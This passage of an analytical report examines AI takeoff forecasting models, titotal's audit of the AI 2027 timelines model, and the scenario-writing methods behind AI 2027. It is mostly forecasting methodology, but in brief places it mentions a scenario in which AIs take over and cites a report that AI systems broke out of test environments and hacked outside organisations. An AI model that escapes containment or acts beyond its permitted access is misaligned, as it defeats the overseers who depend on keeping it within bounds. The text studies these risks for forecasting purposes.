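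Forecasters using the same model can still disagree widely. In August, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead each gave AC a 10% chance of arriving by a date in the first half of 2027. But Kokotajlo gave it a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030, Halstead by January 2050 and Lifland by October 2070. A single story set in 2027 could represent all three forecasts equally well, but it would not show how much they disagree about the chance that AC arrives much later.

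Changes to the equations have sometimes shifted forecasts more than changes to the inputs. When the team replaced its April 2025 timelines model with the AI Futures Model, its median forecast for full coding automation moved three to five years later, mainly because of better modelling rather than new data. In August 2026 the team also began simulating the time needed to train a new AI after each software improvement, which lowered the forecast probability of very fast takeoffs. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that disputes over how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than evidence about particular inputs.

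### A model in which spending is a result

Davidson's model and the AI Futures Model rely on assumptions about how fast spending or computing power will grow. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) instead calculates investment within the model. An imaginary planner divides the economy's output each year between consumption, AI, and other equipment such as factories to maximize the total value of present and future consumption. Epoch AI describes a feedback loop in which investment in AI pays for more effective compute, which automates more tasks, raising output and leaving more to invest.

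Forecasters can therefore use GATE to study questions that they can't study with the AI Futures Model, such as how a tax on AI investment would affect economic growth and, in turn, AI progress. An optional setting gives investors uncertain beliefs about how much computing power automation requires and updates those beliefs as results come in. With this setting, investors' expectations can drive takeoff, which isn't possible in the AI Futures Model because the forecaster fixes the growth of computing power in advance.

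Epoch AI uses the planner as a simplification to avoid guessing how the AI market will be organised, but a planner who serves everyone's consumption may invest very differently from companies racing each other. In the basic version, the planner also foresees the future perfectly. GATE treats better algorithms as a single quantity and leaves out the supply of training data. According to the AI Futures Project, it reaches AGI in 2034 with its median inputs. Epoch AI doesn't claim that GATE is a good model of what happens after AI fully automates research, so it is more useful for studying the approach to takeoff than its final stage.

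### Changing one input at a time

The simplest way to rank a model's drivers is to change each input separately and compare the effects. The table does this for the three-input uplift formula, starting from Kokotajlo's values. An uplift of 4 is the average from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff, and 1.2 is the top of the range in a METR study whose result METR thinks is too low. The 3.5-month doubling time comes from the staff surveys, and the requirement of 32 comes from the full AI Futures Model. The other two alternatives are illustrative.

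| Input | Kokotajlo's value | Alternatives | Date of AC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift now | 2 | 4 or 1.2 | September 2027 or May 2029 | 20 months |
| Doubling time | 5 months | 3.5 or 7 months | November 2027 or February 2029 | 15 months |
| Uplift needed for AC | 20 | 10 or 32 | December 2027 or September 2028 | 9 months |

Present uplift ranks first only because the evidence on it is inconsistent. If better studies narrowed its range to between 1.5 and 3, the difference would fall to 10 months and the doubling time would rank first. A ranking like this therefore depends on both the effect of each input and how unsure forecasters are about it.

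The method also misses interactions. Lowering present uplift to 1.2 delays AC by about 12 months, and lengthening the doubling time to 7 months delays it by about 8. Doing both delays it by 25 months, because AC then requires more doublings and each takes longer.

Davidson ranked the inputs of the 2023 model in this way. The amount of effective compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks mattered most for takeoff speed. The gap between 20% and 100% automation came second, followed by the penalty for researchers working in parallel and the returns to software research. These last two play much the same roles as λ and β. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which presents the model online, calls the ranking a "superficial sensitivity analysis".

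The same input can affect two outcomes in opposite ways. If the requirement for full automation stays fixed, a larger gap between that requirement and the one for the 20% level makes takeoff slower but brings full automation sooner. This is because AI reaches the 20% level earlier and has longer to help with research.

To test its simpler model, METR fixed one input at a time and drew the rest at random, which improves on the basic method of holding the other inputs at single values. The date of 99% automation depended most on β and on how much more capable AI has to become to automate a larger share of research. The relative importance of labour and computing power had little effect, because both grew quickly in the model and could drive progress.

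### Dividing up the uncertainty

Variance-based sensitivity analysis takes this further by changing all the inputs together and working out how much of the spread in the forecast comes from each. For an input *X* and a forecast *Y*,

share due to *X* = Var(average of *Y* for each value of *X*) / Var(*Y*)

where Var is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The share is also the fraction of the variance that forecasters could expect to remove by finding out the true value of *X*.

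Suppose AC requires either 4 or 6 more doublings of uplift, and each doubling takes either 3 or 7 months, with all four combinations equally likely. AC then arrives after 12, 18, 28 or 42 months. The mean is 25 months and the variance is 129. If forecasters learned the doubling time, the remaining variance would be 29 on average, so the doubling time accounts for 100 of the 129, or 78%. The number of doublings accounts for 19%. The last 3% comes from the interaction between the two, which forecasters can't isolate by changing one input at a time.

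These shares are easy to interpret only if the inputs are independent. The AI Futures team links some of its inputs, so that research taste tends to improve quickly in runs where coding ability does. Part of the variance is then shared between the linked inputs, and modelers have to decide how to divide it.

An input's share of the variance also doesn't show whether it is a good target for policy. If forecasters are almost certain how fast computing power will grow next year, that growth contributes little to the variance, but a government could still delay takeoff considerably by restricting chip sales. Variance shares help forecasters decide what to measure, but a government choosing a policy needs to know the effect of changing each input by an amount it could realistically achieve.

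### Keeping only the runs that match an observation

Forecasters can also use a model to work out what a new observation implies, by discarding the runs that don't match it and looking at the rest. Davidson did this in 2023 by redrawing most inputs whenever a sample implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy. This lowered the median gap between 20% and 100% automation from 10,000-fold to about 2,000-fold, which shortened takeoff.

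In an example with invented numbers, research taste improves quickly in 1,000 of 10,000 runs. Some surprising observation matches 30% of these runs but only 1% of the other 9,000. Filtering for runs that match the observation keeps 300 in which taste improves quickly and 90 in which it doesn't, so the probability of quick improvement rises from 10% to 77%. Comparing the inputs of the kept and discarded runs also shows which inputs the observation gives evidence about.

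In November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues on the AI Futures team filtered the runs of their AI Futures Model by how much AI was speeding up progress. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR estimated that scores on an internal index of capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. Since 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast. The team kept only the few runs with an AI-caused speedup of that size in November 2026. In those runs, the median date for SAR was February 2027.

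They set this beside several simpler extrapolations:

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered for a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in AI research taste, continued in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growing effect on research of each extra point on a capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
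| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The filtered model gives the earliest date for two reasons. In the median run that passed the filter, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026, which is a higher level than the straight-line method usually assumes. The model also includes the further speedup as AI automates more research, which most of the simpler methods leave out. The filtered date depends more on the model's feedback equations than the other dates do, so if the feedback is real, the straight-line methods may give dates that are too late.

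The filter is sensitive to the estimated AI-caused speedup, which is very uncertain. METR's 95% interval for the overall speedup was 1.5 to 2.8, and different assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. If AI caused 80% of the extra speed in each case, the AI-caused speedup could be between about 1.1 and 2.5. A filter at the bottom of that range would have kept very different runs. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecasts for SAR became later, because the remaining runs had slower growth than most runs that matched the November figure.

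Filtering also assumes that the equations are right and only the inputs were unusual. When few runs match an observation, it becomes a serious possibility that the equations are wrong. Suppose a forecaster initially saw a 10% chance that the equations were badly wrong, and gave a speedup this large a 20% chance if they were and a 4% chance if they weren't. After seeing the speedup, the forecaster should raise the chance that the equations are badly wrong to about 36%. Lifland and colleagues looked for mistakes in both the inputs and the equations but reached no strong conclusions. Their February 2027 median comes from the unrevised model, so it is weaker evidence than the narrow filter might suggest. The simpler extrapolations support a forecast of 2027 or 2028 without relying on those equations, although several use data from the same company.

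### What the equations leave out

The December 2025 runs show that the way a modeler links inputs can produce what looks like a finding about the world. In 17% of all runs, research taste fed back on itself at least as strongly as in the team's earlier takeoff model. Among runs in which AI overtook human coders in 2027, the figure was 35%, so the model implies that an early takeoff is more likely to be fast. Kokotajlo doubts this because companies would have built up far more computing power by the time of a late takeoff, which might make it faster.

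The ranking leaves out events that aren't in the equations, such as a theft of model weights. Davidson notes that the 2023 model can't directly predict when AI will become better than people at persuasion, or whether a misaligned AI would kill everyone. None of the models described here simulates an accident that turns the public against AI, or a government that speeds up because it thinks a rival is ahead. Modelers can test some of the consequences of such events by hand, for example by stopping the growth of computing power in 2028, but they have to get the probability of such a stop from another source.

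Sarma and colleagues want outside researchers to test the assumptions of influential takeoff models, publish sensitivity analyses, and compare the models' predictions with what happens. These checks would help most with quantities the models include. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that politics, geopolitics, the economy and culture will increasingly determine how AI develops, and that methods for forecasting technical progress often can't be applied to political change, or give the wrong answer when they are.

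The AI Futures team's 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. The model has no input for decisions by governments and companies, so readers have to judge the chance of a slowdown themselves and adjust the forecast. A reader who thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown large enough to push that milestone past 2027 should lower the range to about 25–45%.

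## An outside audit of the AI 2027 timelines model

The AI Futures Model replaced an earlier timelines model, which the team had published with AI 2027 in April 2025 to support the story's dates. The most thorough outside examination of the earlier model was *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that pseudonym. After reading the roughly 300 lines of code, titotal concluded that the model's structure was hard to justify, that almost nobody had checked it against data, and that the write-up misdescribed parts of it.

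### How the model worked

The model forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", roughly an AI that does AI researchers' coding 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as they do. The simpler of its two versions extrapolated METR's time horizons. In early 2025, the best AI had a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate. For the horizon a superhuman coder would need, Lifland chose 10 years of human work and Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 months.

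In each run, the model calculated how long the horizon would take to grow from 15 minutes to the required length, then added a few months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough. Finally, it shortened the total to account for AI helping researchers along the way.

The forecasters were unsure how the horizon would grow, so they divided the runs between three patterns. In 45% of Lifland's runs, the horizon grew exponentially, so every doubling took the same time. In another 45%, growth was "superexponential", with each doubling taking less time than the last. In the remaining 10%, each doubling took longer than the last. Jurkovic's weights were similar.

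### A curve that reaches infinity

Many curves grow faster than an exponential. The write-up gave no equation for the one it used, only the rule that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. titotal turned this rule into a formula. Let *T*₀ be the length of the first doubling and *a* the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. The time needed for *n* doublings is a geometric series:

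*t* = *T*₀ + *T*₀(1 − *a*) + … + *T*₀(1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻¹ = (*T*₀/*a*) × [1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ]

Solving for *n* gives the number of doublings completed by time *t*:

*n* = ln(1 − *at*/*T*₀) / ln(1 − *a*)

The horizon starts at *H*₀ and doubles *n* times, so it is *H*₀ × 2ⁿ. Substituting for *n* gives

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × (1 − *at*/*T*₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − *a*))

The forecasters' central estimate for *T*₀ was 4.5 months, and *a* was 0.1. With those values the formula becomes 15 minutes × (1 − *t*/45)^(−6.58), where *t* is in months. The horizon goes to infinity as *t* approaches 45, because the doubling times (4.5, 4.05, 3.645 and so on) add up to 45 months even though there are infinitely many of them.

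The horizon becomes infinite at *t* = *T*₀/*a*, a date that doesn't depend on the starting horizon or the required one. The formula stops making sense after that date. titotal used it to calculate the horizon in 2030 and got a complex number with a negative real part.

A formula that goes to infinity can still be useful. The simulation stopped the curve once it reached the required horizon, and titotal accepts that such a curve could be a fair approximation over a short period. But the approaching infinity already affects the dates well before 45 months. The table shows this for different values of *a*, starting from a first doubling of 4.5 months and leaving out the help that AI gives to research.

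| How much shorter each doubling is | 15 minutes to 1.5 months of work | 15 minutes to 10 years of work | 15 nanoseconds to 1.5 months of work | Horizon becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (exponential) | 45 months | 73 months | 206 months | Never |
| 5% | 36 months | 51 months | 81 months | 90 months |
| 10% (the model's value) | 29 months | 37 months | 45 months | 45 months |
| 15% | 24 months | 28 months | 30 months | 30 months |

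Going from 15 minutes to 1.5 months of work is roughly a thousandfold increase, or ten doublings, which takes about 29 months on the model's curve. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter, adds only 15 months, for a total of just under 45. With a constant doubling time, this lower starting point would add more than 13 years.

The forecasters' disagreement about the required horizon also makes little difference on this curve. Lifland required a horizon 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, which would put their dates 28 months apart if the doubling time were constant. Under the 10% rule, the gap is about eight months.

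### How much the curve affected the whole forecast

A Reddit user had already tried the 15-nanosecond start in the full simulation, including the exponential runs. The most likely date for a superhuman coder stayed in mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035. Lifland first replied that medians ranging from 2027 to 2035 were hardly the same result, but after more discussion agreed that the model behaved unreasonably when the starting horizon was very low. A forecaster who believed that AI could manage only 15 nanoseconds of work would give fast superexponential growth a probability much lower than 45%. In effect, the team had chosen the 45% with the present horizon in mind, but the code applied it to every horizon.

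The measured horizon therefore affected the full forecast through the runs that were not superexponential, but those runs had limited influence on the median. Suppose for simplicity that all the superexponential runs, 45% of the total, reach the milestone before any of the others. The median is then the date by which another 5% of all runs finish, which is only the earliest eleventh of the remaining runs. A commenter on the critique noticed that if the forecasters became less certain about exponential growth and widened its range of dates, the median would, oddly, move earlier, because the earliest exponential runs would finish sooner.

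Even the "exponential" runs were faster than exponential once the simulation allowed for AI's help with research, because progress gradually speeds up to a much higher rate by the time the superhuman coder arrives. When titotal ran this part of the model backwards, it implied that AI progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster.

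Some readers thought running the equation backwards was unfair, because researchers without useful AI tools work at their normal speed. But the simulation's equation doesn't set that speed as a minimum, so it treats past research as slower than normal. Another commenter suggested counting human and AI contributions separately and letting only the AI part grow. Going back in time, the AI part would then shrink towards zero while the human part stayed the same, so research would approach its normal speed.

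### Reasons to expect faster doublings

The team gave several reasons for superexponential growth besides AI's help with research. One was that longer tasks may need few additional skills. They suggested that going from week-long to year-long tasks might be about half as hard as going from hour-long to week-long ones. Each step is roughly six doublings, and 0.9⁶ is about 0.53, so the 10% rule fits that guess. titotal doubts the guess because an amateur can often get through a week's job by following tutorials, but a year's job may need someone with years of experience. There is also much less training material for AI on long projects.

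Recent data gave the team's view some support. METR had found a doubling time of about 3.5 months for 2024–2025, compared with seven months for 2019–2025. But the shorter figure was based on few models, and the change could have been a single step to a faster exponential. The team also pointed out that companies now released their models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this would make recent progress look faster than it was, which counted against the team's view, and the team agreed to remove the argument.

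Another reason is that an AI better than humans at everything should be able to match them on a task of any length, which suggests an infinite horizon. The team mentioned this argument but was unsure about it, because METR measures whether an AI succeeds, not whether it does better than a human, and even the best human often fails at very long tasks. titotal objected that only an extremely powerful AI could do a task that takes a person a thousand years. Other readers replied that the AI would also get a proportionate amount of time, so it would need great patience but no more intelligence than a graduate.

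That answer makes very long horizons more plausible, but it doesn't explain why AI would reach them so quickly. Near its end, the model's curve goes from tasks of 1,000 work-years to tasks of 10,000 work-years in about five weeks. In a later exchange with the team, titotal asked what could cause this. Companies can't add much computing power or data in five weeks, and another part of the simulation accounts for AI's contribution to research.

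### Six curves through the same points

The team treated the 10% as exact. titotal found this "crazy" because the figure was one of the most influential in the model. The team also fixed the starting horizon at 15 minutes, although METR's measurements had wide error bars.

Fixing *a* makes the range of dates too narrow. The team's 80% interval for the first doubling time was 2.5 to 9 months, so with *a* fixed at 10%, the horizon becomes infinite after 25 to 90 months. If *a* instead had an illustrative 80% interval of 5% to 20%, and both variables were independent and lognormal, the range would widen to about 18 to 122 months. Lifland recalled testing some uncertainty on *a* without seeing a big difference in the results, but had judged this by eye and thought it might be mistaken. A small effect on the overall forecast is plausible, because the exponential runs already covered many later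 dates.

But a wider interval for *a* still assumes that the formula is right. To test this, titotal fitted two formulas to METR's data. One was the superexponential formula, this time with all three of its numbers chosen to fit the data. The other, which titotal calls "quadexp", also has three adjustable numbers and speeds up over time, but never becomes infinite. The two fitted the 11 data points about equally well, but by 2030 the superexponential curve had gone to infinity while quadexp had reached a time horizon of only a few months.

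The critique then draws six curves that someone could defend by choosing which data points to trust. The dates are for Jurkovic's and Lifland's required horizons.

| Assumption about growth | 1.5 months of work | 10 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time, ignoring the earliest AI models | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, including AI's help with research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
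| The 2024–2025 doubling time continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Quadexp, fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at a horizon of 10 hours | Never | Never |

titotal endorses none of them and doesn't consider them equally likely. Mid-2026 has since passed without a superhuman coder, which counts against the two fastest. In early 2025, though, the data could not settle which curve was right, so anyone choosing between them had to rely on other arguments.

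The team accounted for some of this structural uncertainty by dividing its runs among three kinds of growth, but all the superexponential runs used the same rule. The team gave no separate weight to a curve like quadexp, which speeds up without reaching infinity, so the distribution looks narrower than the forecasters' evidence justifies.

### A fit that the simulation ignored

The team preferred the second version of the model, which it called "benchmarks and gaps". This version began with RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks that METR uses to compare AIs with human experts. According to the write-up, the team fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores to predict when AI would match the best human, whose score the team estimated at 1.5. AI's time horizon would then grow until it could handle month-long coding tasks. AI would still have to close several gaps between those tasks and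 real work, such as handling larger and more complex software.

The ceiling of an S-shaped curve is very hard to estimate before growth has clearly slowed. The team assumed a ceiling of 2.0 and reported that values from 1.75 to 2.25 made little difference. All of these are above the human score of 1.5, so AI always reaches that score eventually, but with a ceiling of 1.4 it never would. When titotal let the data determine the ceiling, the fit implied that AI had almost reached it already. Lifland and Kokotajlo rightly replied that this fit was not worth taking seriously, because its ceiling was 0.5 and METR's reference solutions already scored 1.0, though their own ceiling was also a judgement.

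In any case, the simulation never used the fit. Its code contained no RE-Bench calculation, only dates that each forecaster had entered by hand:

| Source of the date | 80% interval for matching the best human on RE-Bench |
|---|---|
| Published curve fit | Early 2026 to early 2027 |
| Jurkovic's input | August 2025 to November 2026 |
| Lifland's input | September 2025 to January 2031 |

titotal at first called the omission a falsehood, then withdrew the word and apologised on finding that a table in the write-up did list the forecasters' dates. The critique still maintains that the write-up implied the fit went into the simulation. Lifland said that the fit had informed the dates, and defended adjusting a statistical result by judgement. Many forecasters do this, and it can improve a forecast. Readers of this write-up, however, could easily have thought that the dates came from data when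 they came mainly from judgement.

This version depended less on the infinite curve, because the horizon only had to reach about 100 hours. By titotal's count, growth in the horizon accounted for about 18 months of the central estimate, and direct guesses about the later gaps accounted for about 24.5 months. At least one of these guesses didn't fit the rest of the model, because it was based on a doubling time of three months late in the process, when the superexponential runs would have shortened it to little more than one month.

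### A graph drawn separately

AI 2027 included a graph of time horizons curving upwards through past data to a superhuman coder in early 2027. Scott Alexander and Kokotajlo later shared versions that added new AI models, and Alexander called the curve "AI 2027's prediction". According to the caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the simulation used 10%. When titotal asked about this, Lifland confirmed that the curve had not come from the simulation and was only meant to give a rough sense of it.

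Lifland then selected simulation runs in which the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, as in the story, and plotted them against the published curve. The runs didn't match the curve well, and Lifland agreed that the graph was not representative. The extra five percentage points had been a crude way to include AI's help with research. Kokotajlo said that plotting a real run would have taken more time, and the approximation had seemed good enough given how uncertain everything was.

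That may be a reasonable excuse for a rough illustration. It is a bigger problem once people add new results to the graph, because a result that lands on the curve seems to confirm the model. Alexander and Kokotajlo had described such results as weak evidence, but readers could learn very little about the simulation from a match with a separately drawn curve.

### The team's reply

Lifland had read a draft of the critique to check for errors. After it was published, he and Kokotajlo thanked titotal, paid a $500 bounty and promised several corrections. They apologised for the graph, agreed to explain that the "exponential" runs also sped up, and accepted that RE-Bench perhaps didn't belong in the model. RE-Bench was partly left over from a version they had built before METR published its time-horizon research.

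They stood by their main conclusion and still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. Lifland still thought 45% was a reasonable weight for superexponential growth and found titotal's quadexp less plausible than their own curve, though they agreed that their choice was fairly arbitrary. Someone who ruled out superexponential growth but accepted the rest of the model would still get a probability above 10% for 2027. The critique didn't claim that 2027 was impossible, though this result is a good answer to anyone who read it that way. A probability just above 10% is still far less alarming than a median of 2027 or 2028.

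Lifland had already prepared a revised model, which gave *a* a range instead of a fixed value and modelled researchers' labour in more detail. Its two versions had medians of 2029 and 2030 and gave a probability of roughly 25–40% by the end of 2027. The revision raised the chance of *eventual* superexponential growth to about 90%, but in most runs that growth started later. titotal saw no justification for the delay. Lifland explained that the argument about skills is stronger for very long tasks, since going from 100 to 1,000 years seems much easier than going from one day to ten. Lifland and Kokotajlo first said the critique would not move their median significantly, but said in a later edit that a significant change was plausible.

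They also disagreed with titotal about when a model is good enough to publish. titotal wants a model to have strong theoretical support or fit existing data well before people base decisions on it. Lifland answered that forecasting AI requires guesses about important quantities that nobody can measure yet, and that publishing the guesses lets others correct them. Lifland considered the model the least bad available and invited critics to build a better one. Another critic didn't object to publishing, but thought the team should have tested the model's sensitivity first and told readers prominently how much the results depended on the superexponential assumption. Lifland agreed that this would have been better in an ideal world, but thought it would have taken much longer and led to similar conclusions about 2027.

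### Whether a few assumptions fix the answer

The blogger nostalgebraist objected more broadly that in forecasts of this kind, a few assumptions determine the answer and the rest of the model adds little. Someone who doubted that AI could rapidly improve itself would find nothing in the calculations to change their mind. Nostalgebraist also worried that pages of numbers would convince other readers who felt unable to dispute them.

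Lifland shared this worry but denied that the team had assumed an intelligence explosion. Many of its takeoff simulations had no software-driven explosion, and in 10% of them superintelligence arrived after 2100 or not at all. A sceptic could also enter different values and get a probability below 50%. So the equations allow both outcomes, but the share of runs with each depends on the ranges the forecasters chose. A sceptic who disagrees with those ranges has little reason to accept the result.

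Nostalgebraist had made a similar argument about Biological Anchors, a 2020 report in which Cotra forecast transformative AI from the computing power needed to train it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reviews how that forecast fared. Nostalgebraist thought the result depended mostly on Moore's law, the long-running growth in computing power per dollar, and mentioned only in passing that the estimate of algorithmic progress was also weak. The main problem turned out to be that estimate, which Cotra had based largely on one paper about image recognition and had said was the part of the model she had researched least.

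Cotra's inputs implied that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew about 10.7-fold. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at the lower rate and 12 at the higher. Cotra's forecast centred on the 2050s and gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now expect. Astral Codex Ten cites the AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn, who had warned that the model was overconfident because it used single values for core inputs such as the rate of algorithmic progress.

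Both models therefore treated an influential but uncertain number as known. In Cotra's case this made the forecast too late, so the mistake doesn't always lead to early dates. When a model is overconfident, it usually makes sense to give more probability to dates on both sides of its range, unless separate evidence indicates the direction of the error.

### How much the mathematics adds

The blogger Dynomight asked how much the mathematics in the AI 2027 forecast added to its authors' judgement. They had used judgement to choose the curve, the weight for each kind of growth, the required horizon and most of the other inputs. One commenter on the critique suggested that forecasters who choose both a formula and its settings by intuition might as well draw the graph by hand. Another saw the model as a check that the authors' views didn't conflict with existing trends. That check is weak if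 someone can find a trend to support almost any date, as titotal's six curves suggest.

Still, the modelling seems to have changed the authors' minds. It was a large part of why Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028, and Lifland's median moved earlier at first, then later after the revision. If they had only adjusted the inputs to match what they already believed, their dates would probably have stayed the same. Lifland admits he probably did some of this unintentionally.

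Forecasters can also use mathematics to see what their assumptions imply. If each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite in under four years, which few people would guess from such a modest-sounding rule. The rule amounts to a story in which long projects keep getting easier for AI until length no longer matters. A reader who sees only the final distribution can't tell that nearly half the runs contain this story, whereas readers of AI 2027 itself can at least see that the authors chose the events.

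titotal could find the hidden assumption because the team had published its code. The code was also the only way to learn that the simulation ignored the RE-Bench fit, and it let a Reddit user replace 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds and run the whole forecast again. Nobody can run that kind of test on the committee vote in AI 2027, because the story has no rule for what the members would do if the evidence were different. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, argues that the way to get criticism this good is to publish a wrong answer in detail and then improve it. The corrections reach readers late, however. Almost a million people had visited the AI 2027 website in the first few weeks, before titotal's critique appeared.

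## What scenario writers report learning

People who write scenarios often say that the writing taught them something. The AI 2027 team, for example, has described its process and the ideas it credits to scenario writing. Such accounts can show that the method can lead to new ideas, but not how often it does or whether the writers would have had the same ideas without it.

### How the team wrote AI 2027

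Kokotajlo described the process to the journalist Jasmine Sun in 2025, in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*. He first tried the form at an online workshop held by AI Impacts, a small forecasting group, where participants wrote timed stories about the future. Many treated the exercise as fiction and wrote about things such as a day in a character's life in 2035, while Kokotajlo put dates on events. His story probably grew into *What 2026 Looks Like*, which he published in 2021 after about two months of half-time work. AI 2027 took about five people more than half a year.

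Kokotajlo and colleagues first wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and repeated the process. After finishing the ending in which the AIs take over, they wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises. That branch took several attempts.

When Kokotajlo and colleagues reached the hardest part of AI 2027, set in 2027, they stopped writing and ran war games. By their count, about 25 games informed the scenario. In the version that the AI Futures Project offers to others, 8 to 14 people play assigned roles for four hours. The game begins in April 2027, when a US company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The team starts there because it considers this the last point in the story that is anywhere near a robust prediction. From there, some games end with governments ceding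 power to the leading company, others include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a world war. The team considered using the events of one game as the plot of AI 2027, but wrote its own and borrowed ideas from the games.

More than 100 people commented on a draft from December 2024. The team spent the next few months responding to the comments while Scott Alexander rewrote the text several times to make it more engaging. The team had little basis for predicting some political events. Kokotajlo asked people in Washington who would win the 2028 presidential election, found that nobody knew, and chose Vice President Vance as a best guess. In an earlier draft, a California AI safety bill, SB 1047, became law, but the team changed this when the bill failed.

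The team built its models during the same months. According to Kokotajlo, it copied its computing power forecast directly into the story, while its security research mainly confirmed that a theft of model weights was likely. AI 2027 is therefore partly the output of models, so we can't credit everything it gets right to the narrative method.

### Three ideas that Kokotajlo credits to the method

While writing *What 2026 Looks Like* year by year, Kokotajlo asked what would happen once everyone was talking to chatbots. He realised that people would ask them about their feelings and opinions, and that companies might respond by training them to give bland official answers. Users would find these answers dull and demand more personality.

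A model of computing power and research speed couldn't have produced this idea, because it doesn't represent what chatbots say or how people react. A modeler could add those things, but only after thinking of them. Two later events resemble the prediction. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, publicly claimed that the company's chatbot was sentient, and in August 2025 OpenAI brought back an older model after users complained that its replacement seemed cold. But such matches are easy to find in hindsight, and two of them are not a systematic test.

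Kokotajlo had the second idea while writing an unpublished scenario at OpenAI. The idea is that if one company pulls ahead in an intelligence explosion, its rivals gain a motive to call for safety rules, even if they showed little interest in them before. For example, if the leader has an 80% chance of reaching superintelligence first and its only rival has 20%, a rule that slows the leader until the two are level would shift 30 percentage points to the rival. A takeoff model could estimate how far ahead the leader is, but it doesn't represent companies' motives. An economist could have reached the same idea with a model of competition, without writing a scenario.

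Kokotajlo's idea is still untested. In August 2026 he told Lawfare, a site about law and national security, that 1,000 AI company employees had signed a petition for governments to have the power to slow AI development. He added that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it. Both are leading companies, so support for such rules isn't limited to trailing companies. But his idea concerns the moment when one company is clearly pulling away, and a company can endorse a petition without giving up much.

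The third idea, and Kokotajlo's favourite, came from a war game. The players' AIs were by then slightly better than human researchers and thought 50 times as fast. The players asked them to build a reliable lie detector for people. The US and China could then use it every day to ask each other's leaders whether anyone under them was breaking a treaty. That would make some treaties possible for the first time. In the game, the president also used the device to test officials' loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup.

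A takeoff model might predict when AIs will be that capable, but not what they will invent or how a president will use it. Nobody can check the idea against events until such AIs exist. Alexander objects in Astral Codex Ten that officials could lie to the president about a secret project, and the president would then pass the test honestly. Testing the whole leadership, as Kokotajlo suggests, would make this harder but would still miss a project none of them knew about.

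Alexander also lists his own conclusions from working on AI 2027, and some of them are much closer to the kind of result a model can produce. One is that openly available AIs won't be a check on the most powerful ones. If the open AIs are a year or two behind those of the leading companies and takeoff also lasts a year or two, they will only be approaching human level when the leaders reach superintelligence. A modeler could get this result by comparing the lag with the length of takeoff.

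Alexander also concludes that AI hacking will frighten people before AI bioterrorism does, because AI is improving especially fast at coding, hacking needs no laboratory, and there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. By August 2026, Lawfare's host could cite AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic that had broken out of test environments and hacked outside organisations. This fits Alexander's prediction, though a forecaster could have made the same prediction from those three reasons without writing a story.

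### Counting the failures

The team chose these examples because they seemed valuable, and nobody has counted the ideas that proved useless. Suppose 25 war games produced ten new ideas each, and five of the 250 turned out to matter. A team that remembered only those five would think highly of war games, although 98% of the ideas were useless. Five important ideas might still be worth the effort, but only if the team could tell them apart from the other 245 at the time.

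There was also no comparison group. A team that spent the same months listing what each government and company wants might have found the same ideas. Kokotajlo attributes the accuracy of his 2021 scenario to having followed AI for years with forecasting in mind. He thinks dozens of people could have done as well but were too busy to write anything down. If he is right, he may mostly have been recording what he already knew when he wrote the scenario.

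The lie detector also came from a player in a game, not someone writing alone. Players in a war game look for advantages for their own side, and a single author may not look as hard for every side. The benefit Kokotajlo describes could therefore come mainly from the other players.

### Forecasting from inside someone else's story

*Scenario Forecasting Workshop* describes a more structured method that Lifland and Charlie Griffin tried in 2024. Each participant wrote a story in five stages, from the present to artificial superintelligence (ASI). Participants then read one another's stories in groups of three. Assuming the events up to a given stage had happened, they forecast the date of ASI, the probability that humanity loses power, and the probability of a good future.

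This adds conditional forecasts to a story, and the answers can show where two people disagree. In the following example, with invented numbers, Ana and Ben read the same story:

| Events that have come true | Ana's median date for ASI | Ben's median date for ASI |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 2032 | 2042 |
| AI does most routine coding by 2026 | 2031 | 2041 |
| AI does all coding at a leading company by 2028 | 2030 | 2039 |
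| AI does most AI research by 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |

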